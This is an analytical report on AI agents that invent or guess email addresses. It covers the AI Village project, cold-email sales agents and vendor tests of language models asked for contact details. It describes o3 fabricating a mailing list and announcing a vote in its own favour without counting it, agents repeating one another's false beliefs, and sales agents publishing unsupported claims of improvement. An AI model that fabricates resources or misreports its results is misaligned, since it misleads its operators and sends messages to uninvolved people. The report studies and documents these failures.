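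Tekofsky also describes o3 regularly putting itself in charge, and the phone fits that habit because it would have made o3 the team's caller. When visitors pressed the agents to vote on who should lead the event, o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Sonnet 3.7 counted them and found nine of 13 against o3.

This doesn't prove that o3 meant to deceive anyone. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the operators reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent stated that it intended to fabricate something and then did. The review could only catch intentions the agents put into words.

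Tekofsky blames the spread of the list on "sycophantic agreement", the tendency of language models to go along with what others tell them. AI Digest's profile of o3 gives this some support. Over o3's whole time in the Village, other agents agreed to 96% of its 192 requests and followed through on 71%. But o3 also agreed to all 51 requests it received, so these agents seem to agree to almost anything, and their agreement doesn't suggest that they trusted o3 in particular. Kozobarich also describes a controlled experiment on what its researchers called the Mandela effect, in which agents heard persuasive but false evidence in a group discussion and later repeated the false claims as memories.

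Agreeableness doesn't explain why the agents ignored the visitors. One possible reason is that visitors were an unreliable source. Some helped, while others asked for emails about budgies or urged the agents to look at pictures of cats. Kozobarich describes what may be the same incident, although in her account the search lasted a day. The agents took the humans' correction for gaslighting, and they treated their logs of a long search for the document as evidence that it existed.

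The Village runs only one copy of each model, with one set of notes, so o3's habits can't be separated from the effects of its earlier notes. The fresh-memory examples suggest that at least the tendency to invent came from the model itself. To test whether the notes explain the rest, a researcher could find the first note that mentions 93 people and check whether the number was marked as a placeholder.

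### An invented list and a guessed address

The list of 93 people was only a number, with no names or addresses. No agent could have sent email to it, so no message could bounce or reach a stranger by mistake. A guessed address, like the one for Dana Whitlock, is intended for a particular person, and email sent to it can do either.

Because the agents never emailed the list, people outside the project were protected, but the agents also got no bounces, the only automatic signal that a guess can produce. An agent that had sent 93 emails to made-up addresses would probably have had dozens of bounces by the afternoon. An agent that searches for a missing file and finds nothing can't tell from that whether the list was lost or never existed.

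The rebuilt lists were riskier because their addresses were real. They belonged to venues and media outlets that had not asked to be on a mailing list for the event. AI Digest doesn't report that the agents sent anything to these lists. If they had, the messages would probably have arrived, and checking the addresses beforehand would not have revealed a problem. The error was describing the contacts as people who had signed up, when the agents had only written to them or looked them up.

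### Later models in the same project

The operators removed o3 at the end of November 2025, after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. In her review of the year, Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, had not made up resources such as a phone or a budget. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only that December, so she had seen little of it.

In June 2026 newer models organised another event in San Francisco, and AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) mentions no invented contacts. This is weak evidence of improvement, since the agents had much less reason to invent them. The operators gave them $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time, and an invitation website collected more than 70 real sign-ups. Some agents in the Village still circulated SHA-256 hashes for others to treat as "ground truth".

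Newer models still adopt one another's mistakes. In *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), the writer Zack M. Davis describes what happened after Davis left a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on its own blog instead and told the other agents that it didn't seem to exist. Opus 4.5 had already replied to the comment, but it misread the website, accepted the report, and published a post saying that it had hallucinated its reply. The agents had believed in a mailing list that didn't exist, and here they made the opposite error by rejecting a real comment. A reader corrected Opus 4.5, which told the other agents of the mistake about an hour after Sonnet 4.5's report.

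Other shared errors have lasted longer. AI Digest (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agents corrected a "year-long misconception" about who could publish websites on GitHub. The Village was then less than 11 months old, so "year-long" is an exaggeration, but the agents may have held the belief for most of that time.

*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer who writes as floomf2653, uses timestamps from the public replay to reconstruct a case from August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market and intended to repay it. After someone broke into its account, another agent, GLM-5.2, began describing requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. Within about half an hour, according to floomf2653, Opus 4.6 had changed a line in its notes from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan. The next day, Opus 4.5 found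 a message in its own account that relayed a request for repayment. The message contradicted the agents' notes, so Opus 4.5 concluded that someone had impersonated it.

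## Agents sending cold sales email on their own

The agents in AI Village had nothing to sell, but other developers have put agents in charge of small businesses and let them look for customers by cold email, which is sales email to people who have had no contact with the sender. Three of these agents, Cipher, Axiom and JackMini, described their campaigns in blog posts published under their own names in spring 2026. The figures in the posts are unaudited, and the posts are also advertising. Cipher offers readers a free consultation, Axiom asks them to subscribe, and JackMini promotes a $29 guide to running this kind of business. A story about an early mistake and a quick fix makes good advertising, so the claimed fixes need more scrutiny than the admitted mistakes.

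### Cipher: eight bounces from nine guesses

Cipher is an AI agent that runs B13 Solutions, which sets up AI agents for small firms and, according to Cipher, has no human employees. In *I'm an AI Agent Doing Cold Outreach*, posted under the name Adam cipher, it reported on its first week of cold email. It had sent about 100 messages, and about 35 had bounced. It had earned nothing and booked no meetings, though most of the emails were less than 48 hours old.

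The first nine emails went to companies whose websites didn't list an address prominently. Cipher guessed an info@ or admin@ address at each company's domain, and eight of the nine bounced. Because the sample is small, the result is compatible with a true bounce rate anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. Even 52% is more than five times the level at which AWS may stop a customer's mail. This result makes Claude Haiku 4.5's clean record with 60 wellness@ addresses in AI Village look more doubtful.

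Cipher blamed a target of ten emails a day for its guessing. Such a target counts messages sent, so an email to a guessed address counts as much as one to a real address.

After the bounces, Cipher began searching each company's site for the phrase "email us" and for email links. It also began checking LinkedIn and the listings of the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that rates businesses. If it found no address, it skipped the company. Cipher claims that its bounce rate then fell to "near zero".

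That claim is hard to reconcile with the totals. The first batch accounts for only eight of the 35 bounces, so about 27 came from the other 91 or so emails, a rate of about 30%. If Cipher changed its method straight after the first batch, 30% is the bounce rate of the addresses it had checked. Cipher also once gives 35% as the bounce rate of "the first batch", but that is the rate for the whole campaign. The first batch's rate was 89%.

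The numbers would fit if Cipher kept guessing for longer than it admits. At a bounce rate of 89%, about 39 guessed emails would produce 35 bounces, and the other 61 emails could then have gone to checked addresses without any bouncing. Another possible explanation is that many of the checked addresses were out of date. A log of each email's date, address, source and result would show which explanation is right, but Cipher published only the totals. The count of eight bounces in nine emails is more credible than the reported improvement, because it is a simple tally of a small batch and doesn't make the agent look good.

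### Axiom: a mail record as proof of an address

Axiom, an experiment by Yonder Zenith LLC, builds websites for small businesses that haven't asked for them. It puts a preview online, creates a payment link and emails the business. By its tenth day it had built more than 20 previews but sent only eight emails. In *Issue #18*, AXIOM Agent blamed the way it looked for addresses. Its program read a firm's home page, then the contact and about pages, and stopped if it found no address. Most of the dentists, plumbers and restaurants on its list had only a contact form.

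Giving up in these cases was the right behaviour, but Axiom treated it as a fault. It reasoned that every business with a domain and a contact form must have an email address, and added a further procedure for sites that showed none:

1. Take the firm's domain from its web address.
2. Build candidate addresses at that domain.
3. Look up the domain's mail record. If there is one, treat the candidates as deliverable.
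4. Return the top two candidates, info@ and contact@, with a flag in the data that marks them as guessed.
5. Add a sentence to the email that Axiom calls a disclosure.

Before the change, the program had found no addresses for five dentists in Chandler, Arizona, or five plumbers in nearby Gilbert. Afterwards it had an address for all ten. It then found addresses for five heating and cooling firms in Tempe and emailed them all. Axiom reported that its coverage had gone from 0% to about 95%, and that the remaining 5% were businesses without working email.

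Axiom is wrong to treat the third step as confirmation that info@ exists, because a mail record covers the whole domain. The lookup would have given the same result for a string of random letters. Even a missing record wouldn't prove that the domain can't receive mail, because the mail standard lets a sender fall back on the domain's ordinary server address.

The argument from the contact form fails for a similar reason. A form can send messages to any mailbox the owner chooses, including a personal Gmail account, or store them on the website. A plumber could therefore have a domain, a mail record and a working form, but no mailbox called info@ or contact@. Axiom's 95% is the share of firms whose domains accept mail, so the program would have reported the same coverage even if none of the addresses existed.

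Axiom published no bounce figures, so nobody outside the project can tell how good its guesses were. Its business plan expected 1% to 2% of cold emails to lead to a sale, or one sale for every 50 to 100 emails. At five emails a day, that is 10 to 20 days of work. If its guesses bounced as often as Cipher's first nine, only about one email would arrive every two days, and delivering 50 to 100 would take 90 to 180 days.

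Axiom's disclosure also leaves the reader to work out that the agent guessed the address. Axiom writes that it is using this address because "your contact form doesn't have a direct email listed". Someone who received the message by mistake most needs to know about the guess, and the sentence includes no request to report the error.

The flag in the data is more useful because an operator could use it to hold those emails for a person to review, or to count their bounces separately. Axiom describes using it only to add the sentence.

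Axiom also found that an address read from a real page may not be genuine. One firm's site still contained johndoe@email.com, a placeholder from the website's template, and the program accepted it. Axiom now rejects common placeholder names such as johndoe@ and yourname@. If somebody owns the johndoe mailbox, checking that it existed would not have caught the error, and a pitch written for a local business would have gone to a stranger.

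### JackMini: bounces that may not come from guesses

JackMini, an AI agent that works with a human partner, Alex, looks for businesses with poor Google Maps listings and emails them every morning to offer a $299 audit. In *I Sent 124 Cold Emails as an AI*, JackMiniAI (2026) reported emailing 124 dentists, lawyers and accountants in Brooklyn and Queens. About eight emails (6.5%) had bounced permanently, about a dozen had drawn out-of-office replies, and nobody had hired it.

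At least some of the info@ addresses that bounced for JackMini may have been guesses. It said that the addresses "on some websites" were abandoned or had never existed, which suggests that the firms had published them. But its proposed fix was to confirm, before sending, that an address appears on the firm's contact page, which would change nothing if the addresses had come from there.

The eight bounces don't prove that JackMini guessed those addresses, since an address copied correctly from a firm's website also bounces if the firm has closed the mailbox. The out-of-office replies are better evidence of delivery than the absence of a bounce, because someone set up each one, presumably on a mailbox they read.

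A week later, JackMini described a different problem in *The AI Agent Builder's Guide to Cold Outreach*. It wrote that all its emails to dentists had gone to the front desk or the practice manager, and none to the dentist who could decide to buy. These messages reached a working mailbox at the right firm, so no bounce could show that they had reached the wrong person. Messages sent to role addresses normally end up this way. JackMini switched to Hunter, a company that sells business email addresses, and asked it only for people with titles such as owner, partner or dentist. JackMini said this improved its contacts "dramatically" but gave no figures.

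JackMini wrote in its 10 April post that it logged each email, but in its 17 April post that it hadn't been tracking which emails went to which contacts. In the later post it also complained that nobody was responding, then said that one version of the email had drawn replies from three dentists. The count of about eight bounces is probably still right, because Gmail sends a notice for each one, but there is little evidence for the agent's explanation of them.

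| | Cipher | Axiom | JackMini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | about 100 | about 14 for the website business | 124 |
| Source of addresses | nine guesses, then websites and listings, by its own account | websites, and guesses where a site had no address | websites, possibly with some guesses |
| Permanent bounces | about 35 | not reported | about 8 |
| Sales from these emails | none | none | none by 10 April |

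### How a sales database works out an address

JackMini's move to Hunter replaced one kind of guess with a better one. Companies that sell contact data don't have a published source for every address. They fill many of the gaps by working out the pattern a company uses for its email addresses and applying it to a person's name.

1. Collect addresses at the company's domain from public pages, together with the names of their owners.
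2. Compare each address with its owner's name to find the pattern.
3. Put the name of the person the customer wants into that pattern.
4. Ask the company's mail server whether it accepts the result.

Suppose a database contains the addresses of three employees at Harrow Tools, the made-up firm from the opening section: p.osei, m.lund and r.batra. Each is an initial, a dot and a last name, so the database would offer d.whitlock for Dana Whitlock. A language model given only her name would probably write dana.whitlock. Both are guesses, but the first is based on evidence about this firm.

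According to Hunter's API documentation, a search on a domain returns the company's usual address pattern, whether the domain is accept-all (accepts mail sent to any address), and a list of addresses. Each address is marked "found" if Hunter saw it on a public web page, or "inferred" if Hunter worked it out from the person's name and the pattern. For found addresses, Hunter lists up to 20 sources, with the dates it first and last saw the address there. It plans to add a third value for addresses it once found on a page but hasn't confirmed in the last 90 days. An agent that uses Hunter can therefore check where an address came from before sending anything.

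ZeroBounce offers a similar service and warns that a company may use more than one email address pattern, so several can get a "high confidence" rating. The company may have changed its system or made an exception for a second employee with the same name. ZeroBounce checks the addresses it has built and reports whether they are valid.

EmailVerify.io's *Email Finder* generates up to 25 combinations of a person's name, such as john.smith and j.smith, tests each against the company's mail server, and shows the ones that pass. This finds many real addresses, but the test can't show who owns them. If John Smith has left the company and j.smith belongs to Jane Smith, the tool will present her address as his. Trying more combinations makes this more likely. If each of the 25 had an independent 1% chance of belonging to another employee, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99²⁵,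 or about 22%. The 1% is made up, and the real figure would be much lower at a small firm.

Hunter is more cautious when a name is ambiguous. According to Hunter's *Email Finder*, if a customer knows only the initial of a last name, Hunter returns the full name when only one person at the company matches, and no address when several do. Hunter also checks inferred addresses before returning them. If it can't confirm one, it may return an older stored address or one at an accept-all domain, which Hunter acknowledges is less certain.

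### What "verified" and "guessed" mean

The vendors sort addresses by status, but they use different words and draw the lines in different places.

Ocean.io's *Email Status Filter* distinguishes verified, catch-all and guessed addresses in search results, and describes a guessed address as an estimate based on common patterns or public data. FindThatLead's *How reliable are the emails?*, last updated in December 2023, also uses the label "guessed". It warns that such addresses may bounce more and strongly recommends sending only to addresses labeled "correct".

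LeadIQ's *Capturing Verified Emails* defines a verified address as one that the mail server at the recipient's company accepted, and estimates that such an address is about 95% likely to be accurate. If the server accepts every address or rejects the check, LeadIQ marks the address as unverified. An address guessed from a pattern would therefore count as verified if the server accepted it. LeadIQ charges the same for verified and unverified addresses.

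Apollo, a sales platform that supplies contact data, used to mark guessed addresses separately. An older version of its API documentation includes a field for Apollo's confidence in an "extrapolated" email. Store Leads' *Configurable Email Statuses* (2022) announced that customers who drew contacts from Apollo could now include extrapolated addresses, having previously received only verified ones. Apollo's current list of statuses has no "extrapolated" label. Its "unverified" status covers addresses in which Apollo has low confidence, but also some that customers typed in or imported from their own records, so an agent can't tell from the status alone whether an address is a weak guess or came from a customer.

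| Vendor | Passed the vendor's checks | Built from a pattern | At an accept-all domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | valid | inferred | accept-all |
| Ocean.io | verified | guessed | catch-all |
| FindThatLead | correct | guessed | catch all |
| LeadIQ | verified | no separate label | unverified |
| Apollo | verified | no separate label | catch-all |

Hunter treats where an address came from separately from whether it works, so an address can be both inferred and valid. Hunter is less clear about its confidence score. Its instructions for programmers define the score as the probability that the address is correct, while *Domain Search*, written for ordinary customers, describes it as an estimate of how likely the address is to be deliverable. These definitions differ because a deliverable address can belong to the wrong person, such as Jane Smith when the intended recipient is John.

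Apollo says it does more than ask the mail server whether an address exists. It also checks whether the address has sent or received mail through the millions of mailboxes that customers have linked to Apollo. It says this helps it identify real addresses at accept-all domains, whose servers accept mail for any address. The method is plausible because past traffic is evidence that an address is real, but it says little about whether the person still works there. Apollo gives the example of Terry, who left his company a month ago and whose mail now goes to a shared inbox. His old address would have plenty of past traffic. Apollo has a separate status for contacts who have changed jobs, which helps once it has learned of the move.

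Apollo says 91% of its verified addresses are accurate and 9% bounce. It attributes most of these bounces to causes such as full mailboxes, blocked senders and unresponsive servers, and only a very small part to addresses that don't exist. Apollo doesn't publish the breakdown, so its figures don't show whether its customers risk a review at AWS. It refunds customers when a verified address bounces within 30 days, which gives it a reason to remove dead addresses but no similar reason to remove ones that belong to somebody else.

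One vendor's test of address finders suggests that addresses at the wrong company can be as common as addresses that bounce. Dropcontact's *Email Finder & Enrichment Comparison 2025* ran 20,000 names through 15 address finders. AeroLeads returned 8,650 addresses, of which 1,298 (15.0%) bounced permanently. Another 1,273 (14.7%) were at domains that Dropcontact judged completely inconsistent, presumably with the person's employer. The two groups add up to almost exactly Dropcontact's total of unusable addresses, so they hardly overlap, and a customer who tracked only bounces would have missed about half of the errors. Dropcontact sells a competing product and had an incentive to highlight rivals' failures, so the figures are better read as an example of what can go wrong than as a measure of the industry.

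### When the database and the sender are one system

At least one vendor steers customers away from using a language model to find email addresses. Clay sells software for building sales lists, which includes a web-research agent called Claygent. When a customer asked for help finding work emails with Claygent, a member of Clay's support staff replied that it was "never intended to be the primary tool for finding emails" and recommended Clay's email "waterfall", which finds and validates addresses. A waterfall typically queries several data providers in turn until one returns a result.

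This removes the model's own guesses but not the providers'. Suppose the first two providers find nothing for Dana Whitlock and the third returns d.whitlock, marked as inferred. If the software saves the address in a "work email" column without that mark, the agent that writes the message will treat it like one Whitlock gave out herself. The agents in AI Village similarly came to treat o3's invented mailing list as real.

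Newer products give people fewer chances to notice a guessed contact detail. Mimecast's *Agentic AI in Lead Generation* describes tools that choose prospects, look up their details, write and schedule messages, handle replies and book meetings in a single automated workflow. Mimecast, which sells email security and profits from concern about unwanted mail, reviewed two of these tools, Instantly.ai and GoZen.io, and does not consider them inherently malicious. Some of these workflows also rotate between sending accounts. That could weaken the main penalty for bad addresses, because a provider that suspends one account for its bounces may leave the others running.

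Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* describes an agent's emails in detail but leaves out the addresses. It includes interviews with ColonistOne, an agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, and its creator, Jack Parnell, who had asked it to market a social network for AI agents. Between 1 June and 3 September 2026, ColonistOne sent 2,150 unsolicited emails, nearly all of them to researchers, asking whether it had reinvented a result in their field. It sold nothing in these emails and limited itself to 50 a day. About 60 researchers replied, some of them angrily. This reply rate of 2.8% doesn't show what happened to most of the other emails.

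The interview doesn't cover how ColonistOne found the addresses or how many emails bounced. Researchers often publish their email addresses, so the agent may have had a real source for most of them. The agent told the newspaper that its detailed session logs disappear after 30 days, so neither it nor Parnell could now trace where it got an address it used in the summer, unless its notes or mail account recorded the source.

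## Two tests of the email addresses that models supply

The sales agents kept such poor records that their bounced emails don't show how often a model supplies a wrong address. Two companies have measured this more directly by asking AI systems for hundreds of addresses and checking the answers. Hunter, the address seller that JackMini turned to, tested nine language models and four chat apps in 2026. BuzzStream, which sells software for pitching stories to the press, tested only Google's AI Mode, a form of search in which a language model writes the answer. Its study, *Can AI Mode Find Email Addresses?*, covers about 475 journalists. Each company sells the remedy its study recommends, but both published enough numbers for readers to check some of the arithmetic.

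### How Hunter ran its test

Hunter published its study on 1 September 2026. Ziemek Bućko, a content manager and analyst there, began with 125 real companies. Twenty-five were famous, such as Shopify and Figma, 50 were mid-sized, and 50 were small agencies and newly funded startups. For each company Bućko chose two or three roles that a salesperson might want to reach, such as head of marketing or founder, which gave 305 requests to find one person's address. Hunter put each request to the models in three ways, always in a new conversation:

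1. a plain request to find the address;
2. the same request from a user who says they are running a cold outreach campaign;
3. an instruction to act as the user's sales assistant, not to leave the email blank, and to give a best guess if unsure.

Each model therefore received 915 prompts. Six were commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other three were open models that Hunter ran on its own machines. None could search the web or use any other tool, so their answers could draw only on their training. The prompts also gave a role instead of a name, so a model had to identify who ran marketing at the company before it could get that person's address right.

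Hunter ran every answer through its own mailbox checker, the Email Verifier. It made over 2,000 checks and got a result for 1,604 addresses. Of these, 76% were invalid, 14% were valid, and 10% were at accept-all domains.

The models differed widely. The last column below divides Hunter's second figure by its first.

| Model | Requests that got an address | Requests that got a valid address | Valid share of addresses given |
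|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 19.5% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 1.4% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 | 33% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15% | 1% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |

Hunter also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 but gave no separate results for them. The percentages in the lower rows are rough because they represent few addresses (Gemma's 2% is only about 18). Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what open models could do by the time of the study.

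Hunter's results don't support, as a general rule, its conclusion that the models more willing to give an address "are just wrong more confidently". GPT-5.5 was the most willing of the seven and also the most accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely answered, and about two-thirds of the addresses it gave were wrong or unconfirmed. The description does fit Llama, which supplied more addresses than Gemini 3.7 Flash and got almost none right.

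### Why 76% is worse than the best model's 45%

Of the addresses GPT-5.5 gave on its own, 45% were invalid. The 76% is higher because it pools the addresses from all the models, including those a GPT-5.5 user would never have seen, and counts each one equally. Llama alone contributed about 300 addresses, of which only about nine were valid, and this raised the pooled rate considerably.

The mix of models can't be the whole explanation, though. If each percentage in the table refers to 915 prompts, the seven models together supplied about 1,300 addresses, and about 27% of those were valid, compared with only 14% in the pool. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash together would have supplied nearly 300 valid addresses, but 14% of 1,604 is only about 225. Adding bad addresses from other runs would lower the percentage but not the number of valid ones, so Hunter must have left out some valid addresses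 or used different bases for different figures.

Hunter may have counted each address once, however many times it came up. A correct address is the same in every answer, whereas wrong guesses vary, so removing duplicates would remove more of the valid addresses. Hunter doesn't explain how it built the pool.

Hunter's comparison of famous and obscure companies has a similar problem. It reports invalid addresses for 71% of the contacts at famous companies, 74% at mid-sized ones and 71% at small ones. The average of three groups can't be higher than all of them, so these figures can't have the same basis as the 76%. The comparison between the groups may still hold. If so, models do no better with Shopify than with a little-known startup, perhaps because even a large amount of text about a company may not include its employees' addresses.

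The 76% therefore describes the particular models and prompts that Hunter chose. Hunter has since used the figure more loosely, in an October 2026 guide to its own product. The guide tells readers that anyone who asks an assistant "like ChatGPT or Claude" for a marketing executive's address will get a confident answer that is wrong 76% of the time (Hunter, 2026). But in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 gave no address for 96% of requests, and most of the few addresses that the ChatGPT app gave were valid.

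### What the wording of the request changed

The same models refused more or less often depending on how the user asked. They refused 27% of plain requests and gave a specific address for 12%. The other 61% presumably got something in between, such as advice on where to look. Refusals rose to 47% when the user mentioned a cold outreach campaign and fell to 1% when the user told the model not to leave the email blank.

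Stating the purpose made the models more cautious, but nearly all of that caution disappeared when the third prompt demanded an answer, even though that prompt also made clear that the address was for sales. Unlike the others, the third prompt gave the model a job as a sales assistant, told it not to leave the address blank and invited a guess. Hunter didn't test these changes separately, so it's unclear which of them had the effect.

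Hunter calls the results "fabrications", which is too harsh for some of them. If a user asks for a best guess and the model gives one, labelled as a guess, the user has got what they asked for. Hunter logged how often the models hedged but doesn't report the count. Across all three phrasings, the seven models in the table supplied an address for about 20% of requests on average. Unless the two models without published results behaved very differently, many replies to the third prompt neither refused nor contained an address. A refusal rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that the models supplied an address the other 99% of the time.

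An outreach agent can face much the same pressure without an insistent user. An email tool's recipient field can't be left blank either, and Cipher attributed its guesses to its daily email target. An operator who tells an agent to complete every row of a spreadsheet gives it an instruction close to Hunter's third prompt, probably without meaning to ask for guesses.

Hunter saw a related effect when it pasted ten companies into one message. The models tended either to refuse the whole list or to fill in every row, and most of the addresses they filled in were made up. Qwen refused 23 of 25 cold-outreach requests about a single company, but completed every table when the same request covered ten. An empty table column probably leads a model to write an address, as a recipient field does. A test that asks about one company at a time may underestimate how much a model will invent when an agent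 works through a list.

AI Mode sometimes declined at first to share a journalist's address on privacy grounds, but BuzzStream found that repeating the request could be enough to get it. When Vince Nero, BuzzStream's director of content marketing, asked again about a reporter at the Palm Beach Post, AI Mode gave the address. It also turned down requests for a Gmail address, yet 22 of the 210 addresses it found for the study were Gmail addresses.

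### The chat apps

Unlike the bare models, the consumer apps can search the web. Hunter tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude by hand with search switched on, pasting in ten companies at a time until each app had covered 60.

| App | What it returned | How the addresses checked out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 162 addresses for every 100 contacts requested | about 4 in 10 invalid |
| ChatGPT | 10 addresses, all of which it had found published on the web | 8 valid |
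| Perplexity | refused, citing European privacy law | – |
| Claude | none | – |

ChatGPT's success rate looks much better than Gemini's, but it is based on only ten addresses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Gemini probably also found many more working addresses in total. If the 60 companies had the study's average of 2.4 contacts each, Gemini returned nearly 240 addresses, and well over 100 of them may have been usable.

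A salesperson who checks addresses before sending might reasonably prefer Gemini's long list, but an agent that sends without checking would do far better with ChatGPT's ten. A bounce rate of 40% is far above the level at which Amazon may stop a customer's mail, and Hunter doesn't report that Gemini marked which addresses were guesses.

### What lookup tools added

Hunter then repeated the 915 prompts with GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in its test, this time connected to three of Hunter's own services. One lists the people Hunter has on record at a company, another finds a named person's address, and the third is the Email Verifier. The model usually searched the company's domain first, tried the address finder if the right person wasn't listed, and checked candidates before answering. It made nearly 5,000 tool calls, or about five per prompt. If it could not verify an address, it reported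 that instead of guessing.

The table shows what happened to each 100 requests. Hunter published the figures for valid addresses, and the others follow from its percentages.

| Result per 100 requests | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with Hunter's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Valid address | 19.5 | 78.1 |
| Invalid address | about 19 | about 3 |
| Address given, but neither valid nor invalid | about 4 | about 11 |
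| No address | 58 | 8 |

The model answered more than twice as often and gave about a sixth as many invalid addresses. A third of the prompts still told it not to leave the email blank, but it now had real addresses to give. Of the addresses it gave, 3% were invalid, slightly above the bounce rate Amazon recommends.

The improvement is large enough that some of it must be real, but the design favours Hunter. GPT-5.5 had no tools in the first run, and Hunter didn't run the same prompts with ordinary web search, which many agents have. Web search alone might have produced some of the gain, and the ten ChatGPT addresses are too few to estimate how much.

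Hunter also scored the answers with the same Email Verifier that the model had used to check its candidates before answering. If the verifier wrongly passes an address, the model will offer it and Hunter will count it as a success. The procedure itself therefore accounts for most of the fall in invalid addresses. An independent checker or a real mailing would have given a fairer score.

On the same 305 requests, Hunter's database without a model produced a valid address 64% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the model with tools. Hunter credits the difference to the model's judgement in retrying searches from a different angle and picking the best candidate. That may be right, but the model also had the address finder, while the database run used only the company search and the verifier. Hunter charges for these services by use, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that a model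 works best when it calls them about five times per question.

### AI Mode and the journalists

BuzzStream's test is closer to how a publicist would work, because it started from named people and used a system that searches the web. Nero asked AI Mode for the addresses of 500 journalists and kept 476 usable entries (the article also gives the number as 475). The article is undated, but Google introduced AI Mode in 2025, so the test was run that year or later.

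AI Mode found an address for 210 of the journalists (44.1%). Nero checked these with NeverBounce, an address checker, which rated 69.3% as valid and 22.2% as accept-all. AI Mode therefore found a valid address for about 31% of the journalists. BuzzStream's summary gives this figure as about 44%, which is the share for whom AI Mode found any address.

When AI Mode couldn't find an address, it sometimes offered a likely one based on the publication's usual pattern. BuzzStream reports that about 62% of these guesses were valid or accept-all, nine were wrong, and the checker could not decide on five. Those 14 make up the other 38%, so there were only about 37 guesses in all. With so few guesses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 76%. The 62% also counts every guess at an accept-all domain as a success, so it can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 46%, which counts only valid addresses.

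AI Mode's answers also changed when the same question was repeated. Nero asked about one reporter at a chain of local business newspapers and got a guess based on a pattern. When he asked again in a new window, AI Mode gave a firm answer and cited the "About Us" page of one of the chain's papers, a source it had missed the first time. If the study asked each question only once, as it seems to have done, it can't distinguish addresses that are hard to find from addresses that the search happened to miss.

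AI Mode read addresses from author pages, PDF documents and social media posts up to almost two years old, but it missed some that were one click away. A USA Today reporter's page linked to an email address through JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, and AI Mode overlooked the link and guessed the address from the pattern. It worked out one writer's address when a word replaced the "@" but failed to do the same with Nero's.

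BuzzStream recommends its own product, ListIQ, which builds lists of journalists from news searches. BuzzStream reports that ListIQ found 365 addresses, or 82.0% of the 476. But 365 is 76.7% of 476, so either the count or the total is wrong. Almost the same share of the addresses each system found were valid (70.4% for ListIQ and 69.3% for AI Mode), so ListIQ's advantage was that it found more addresses.

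### Why guesses about journalists fail

To guess a work address from a pattern, an agent needs both the right domain and the right form of the name. The domain is easy to find for Dana Whitlock, the made-up marketing director at Harrow Tools. It is often harder to find for a journalist, because a byline shows where an article appeared, not who provides the writer's email. If an agent has a 70% chance of choosing the right domain and a 70% chance of then getting the name right (both figures are made up), the whole address is right 49% of the time.

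BuzzStream's *We Tested Email Lookup Tools*, an earlier study, gives several reasons why the domain is hard to guess.

- **Ownership.** A large publisher may use one domain for all its titles. Writers at Esquire have addresses at hearst.com, the domain of the magazine's owner.
- **Freelance work.** BuzzStream cites a Pew Research figure that 34% of US journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023. It gives the example of a British freelancer who writes for seven national newspapers and has no address at any of them.
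- **Job changes.** Journalists move often, and some leave for newsletters of their own. A guess based on an old byline may point to a mailbox that has closed or that a colleague now reads.
- **Several domains.** The staff of People magazine use at least three, and a lookup tool that has no record of the person may simply pick one.

An answer can look well sourced and still be wrong. When asked about a writer at Bon Appétit, AI Mode replied that no address was publicly listed but that contact databases gave one at Epicurious, a sister title. Nero tried that address, and the mail system could not find it. ListIQ supplied one at Condé Nast, which owns both titles. AI Mode appears to have repeated a bad database entry rather than invented the address. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* similarly found that 59% of the sources AI models cited for company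 phone numbers were third-party sites rather than the company's own.

### A valid mailbox and the right person

Hunter and BuzzStream both scored each email address by whether a server would accept mail for it. In these studies, neither checked whether the mailbox belonged to the person requested. In Hunter's test, a model could have named the wrong marketing director, or picked someone in the right department whose address was better documented, and still scored a success.

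In BuzzStream's earlier study, staff looked up 553 journalists with several address finders, then checked the results by searching by hand for each person's current employer and address. The finders gave the correct address 38% of the time, a wrong one 34% of the time and nothing for the remaining 28%. So 53% of the addresses they returned were right, although the finders that gave a confidence score averaged 87.5. Of the wrong addresses, 59% were at accept-all domains and would not normally bounce, so about one lookup in five gave a wrong address that the sender would have no reason to doubt.

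These were ordinary lookup tools, not language models, and BuzzStream had the same interest in finding them poor. BuzzStream's *Introducing ListIQ, Your Tool For Building Targeted, Relevant Media Lists* cites their failures as a reason to use the new product. But anyone could repeat the hand check, and it measures what a sender wants to know. AI Mode's 22.2% of accept-all addresses might look very different after the same check.

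In October 2026 Hunter looked up 488 US executives from its database on LinkedIn, checking whether each profile seemed genuine and whether the person still held the job. Hunter reports that 88% of contacts with a valid address passed, against 55% of those at accept-all domains. If the 88% applied to the run with lookup tools, about 69 requests in 100 would have led to the right kind of person at a working address, instead of 78. This adjustment is rough, because Hunter's rule for spotting fake profiles was crude and the two groups of contacts were different.

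Lookup tools can also attach real details to the wrong company. Hunter tested five services, including its own, on 20 real companies and two made-up websites. All five returned no company for the made-up sites, but each matched at least one real website to the wrong firm. One service identified Walmart as a one-person consultancy, and Hunter's own identified x.com as Alphabet's research lab. If an agent then wrote to someone at the wrong firm, the message would reach a real stranger, and the agent would get no bounce to alert it to the mistake. An agent with these tools should invent far fewer contacts than a model working from memory, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes may reach real people.

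### Independent measurements

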